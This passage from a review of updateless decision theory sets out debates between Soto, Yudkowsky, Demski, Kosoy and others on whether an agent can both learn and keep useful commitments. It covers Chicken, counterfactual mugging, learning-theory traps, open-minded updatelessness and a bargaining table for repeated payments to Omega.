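Soto argues that the agent cannot avoid the choice by learning everything and deciding afterwards which facts to use, because the same problem arises for the procedure that makes this decision. If the procedure takes the facts into account, the agent's behaviour still depends on them, and others can exploit that. If it ignores the facts, the agent has been updateless. For example, a driver in Chicken might plan to watch her opponent and then decide whether to let what she sees affect her. If seeing her opponent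 dare could lead her to swerve, her opponent has a reason to dare.

Yudkowsky objected that updateless agents need not fear information. They can learn anything, because they respond to what they learn as their past selves would have wanted. Soto agreed, and admitted to having caricatured updateless agents as scared. In his view, an agent must still use its prior to decide in advance whether its future acts should depend on a given fact, and agents with different priors will decide differently and may then clash. Soto's answer seems correct, and it leaves the trade-off in place, since an agent can know a fact and still lose by acting on it or by having committed not to.

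Soto compares harmful facts to the traps that learning theorists study, which are actions with irreversible consequences. *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism* gives an example with two possible worlds. In one, a certain first move leads to Heaven forever and any other leads to Hell. In the other, the outcomes are reversed. No learning method does well in both, because the agent finds out which world it is in only after it has moved. Proofs that a method learns well often assume that there are no traps. Soto mentions unpublished results, by a researcher who writes as Diffractor, on updateless policies that do well in the long run. These results similarly assume a limit on how much information would be harmful to learn.

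One of Soto's readers suggested a general rule of updating on one's own calculations but not on observations. An agent that followed it would never have a reason to avoid thinking. It would keep paying in the mugging decided by a coin, but in the one decided by a digit of pi it would stop once it had calculated the digit. Soto replied that there may be no sharp line between the two kinds of information, and that rivals who didn't follow the rule might profit from those who did. The reader was willing to accept some losses and asked for a realistic bargain in which they would matter, but the exchange ended without one.

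Vanessa Kosoy, who works on the mathematics of learning, took a similar position in a December 2025 review of Demski's essay. She agrees that an agent can't be both perfectly updateless and able to learn, and would have it rely on its prior for questions about physics but on learning for questions about logic. She believes a condition from her theory of agents implies something like Eventual Learning, but has not yet proved it.

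### Whether open-mindedness softens the trade-off

Macé and colleagues propose open-minded updatelessness, the idea that an agent should sometimes revise its prior. Soto doesn't think this apparent compromise weakens the trade-off. Soto sees it as a way to look for partial commitments that seem good given what people now know about games, which is itself a kind of prior.

A defender of open-mindedness replied that if an agent knows of a specific reason why staying open-minded would do harm, such as a rival who punishes it, its open-minded reasoning can lead it to stop. If it knows of no such reason, the defender argued, it would be arbitrary to assume that open-mindedness does more harm than good. This defence is reasonable, but it doesn't show that staying open-minded is harmless, and Soto never claimed that the harm always outweighs the benefit.

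How much open-mindedness helps also depends on what has gone wrong. One of its proposers pointed out that they meant an agent to revise its prior after philosophical reflection as well as after thinking of new possibilities. Reflection might well persuade an agent that it should never have taken the lizards seriously. But the endless mugging contains no new possibility, and reflection gives the agent no reason to doubt that the coin was fair, so an open-minded agent would apparently keep paying. Only a rule like Eventual Learning makes it stop, but that rule also gives it a reason to bind itself.

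Demski thinks the agent can have some of both benefits by paying Omega a limited number of times. A critic answered that someone with five cakes can eat some and keep others but can't do both with any one cake. Demski saw no conflict between the two views, and there doesn't seem to be one, because the agent must either pay or refuse each week but needn't make the same choice every week. The critic's more serious doubt was whether any general theory could determine which updates are safe, since someone could punish an agent for updating on anything. The critic preferred to study the priors people actually have and the situations they face.

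Demski suggests deciding how many times to pay by letting the heads world and the tails world bargain with each other. Suppose Omega will ask five times and the agent starts with $500. If the bargain maximises the product of the agent's final wealth in the two worlds, the agent pays twice.

| Times the agent pays | Final wealth on heads | Final wealth on tails | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $500 | $500 | 250,000 |
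| 1 | $10,500 | $400 | 4,200,000 |
| 2 | $20,500 | $300 | 6,150,000 |
| 3 | $30,500 | $200 | 6,100,000 |
| 4 | $40,500 | $100 | 4,050,000 |
| 5 | $50,500 | $0 | 0 |

Demski calls this analysis a toy, and its result depends on what happens if the two worlds fail to agree. The table assumes that both would be left with nothing, but an agent that has seen tails could refuse to pay and keep its $500. Under the later proposal in *Geometric UDT*, the fallback is to do what an updateful agent would do, which here means refusing every time. Any payment would leave the tails world worse off than this fallback, so the agent would never pay, even in Nesov's original mugging, unless the heads world could offer something else in return. A bargain that protects the agent from endless payments may therefore also give up the gains that made UDT attractive.

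Few results so far concern updateless agents that learn from experience. *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax*, an unsigned working note, extends the theorem from *Understanding Trust* to an agent that learns the value of its choices by making them repeatedly, so its errors shrink to zero on average. This extension wouldn't help with the old coin, because an agent that has seen tails never experiences what it would have received on heads. According to *Abram Demski*, a mentor profile at the research training programme MATS, Demski has lately given less priority to perfecting decision theory and now studies when one learner should trust another, using agents that do update.
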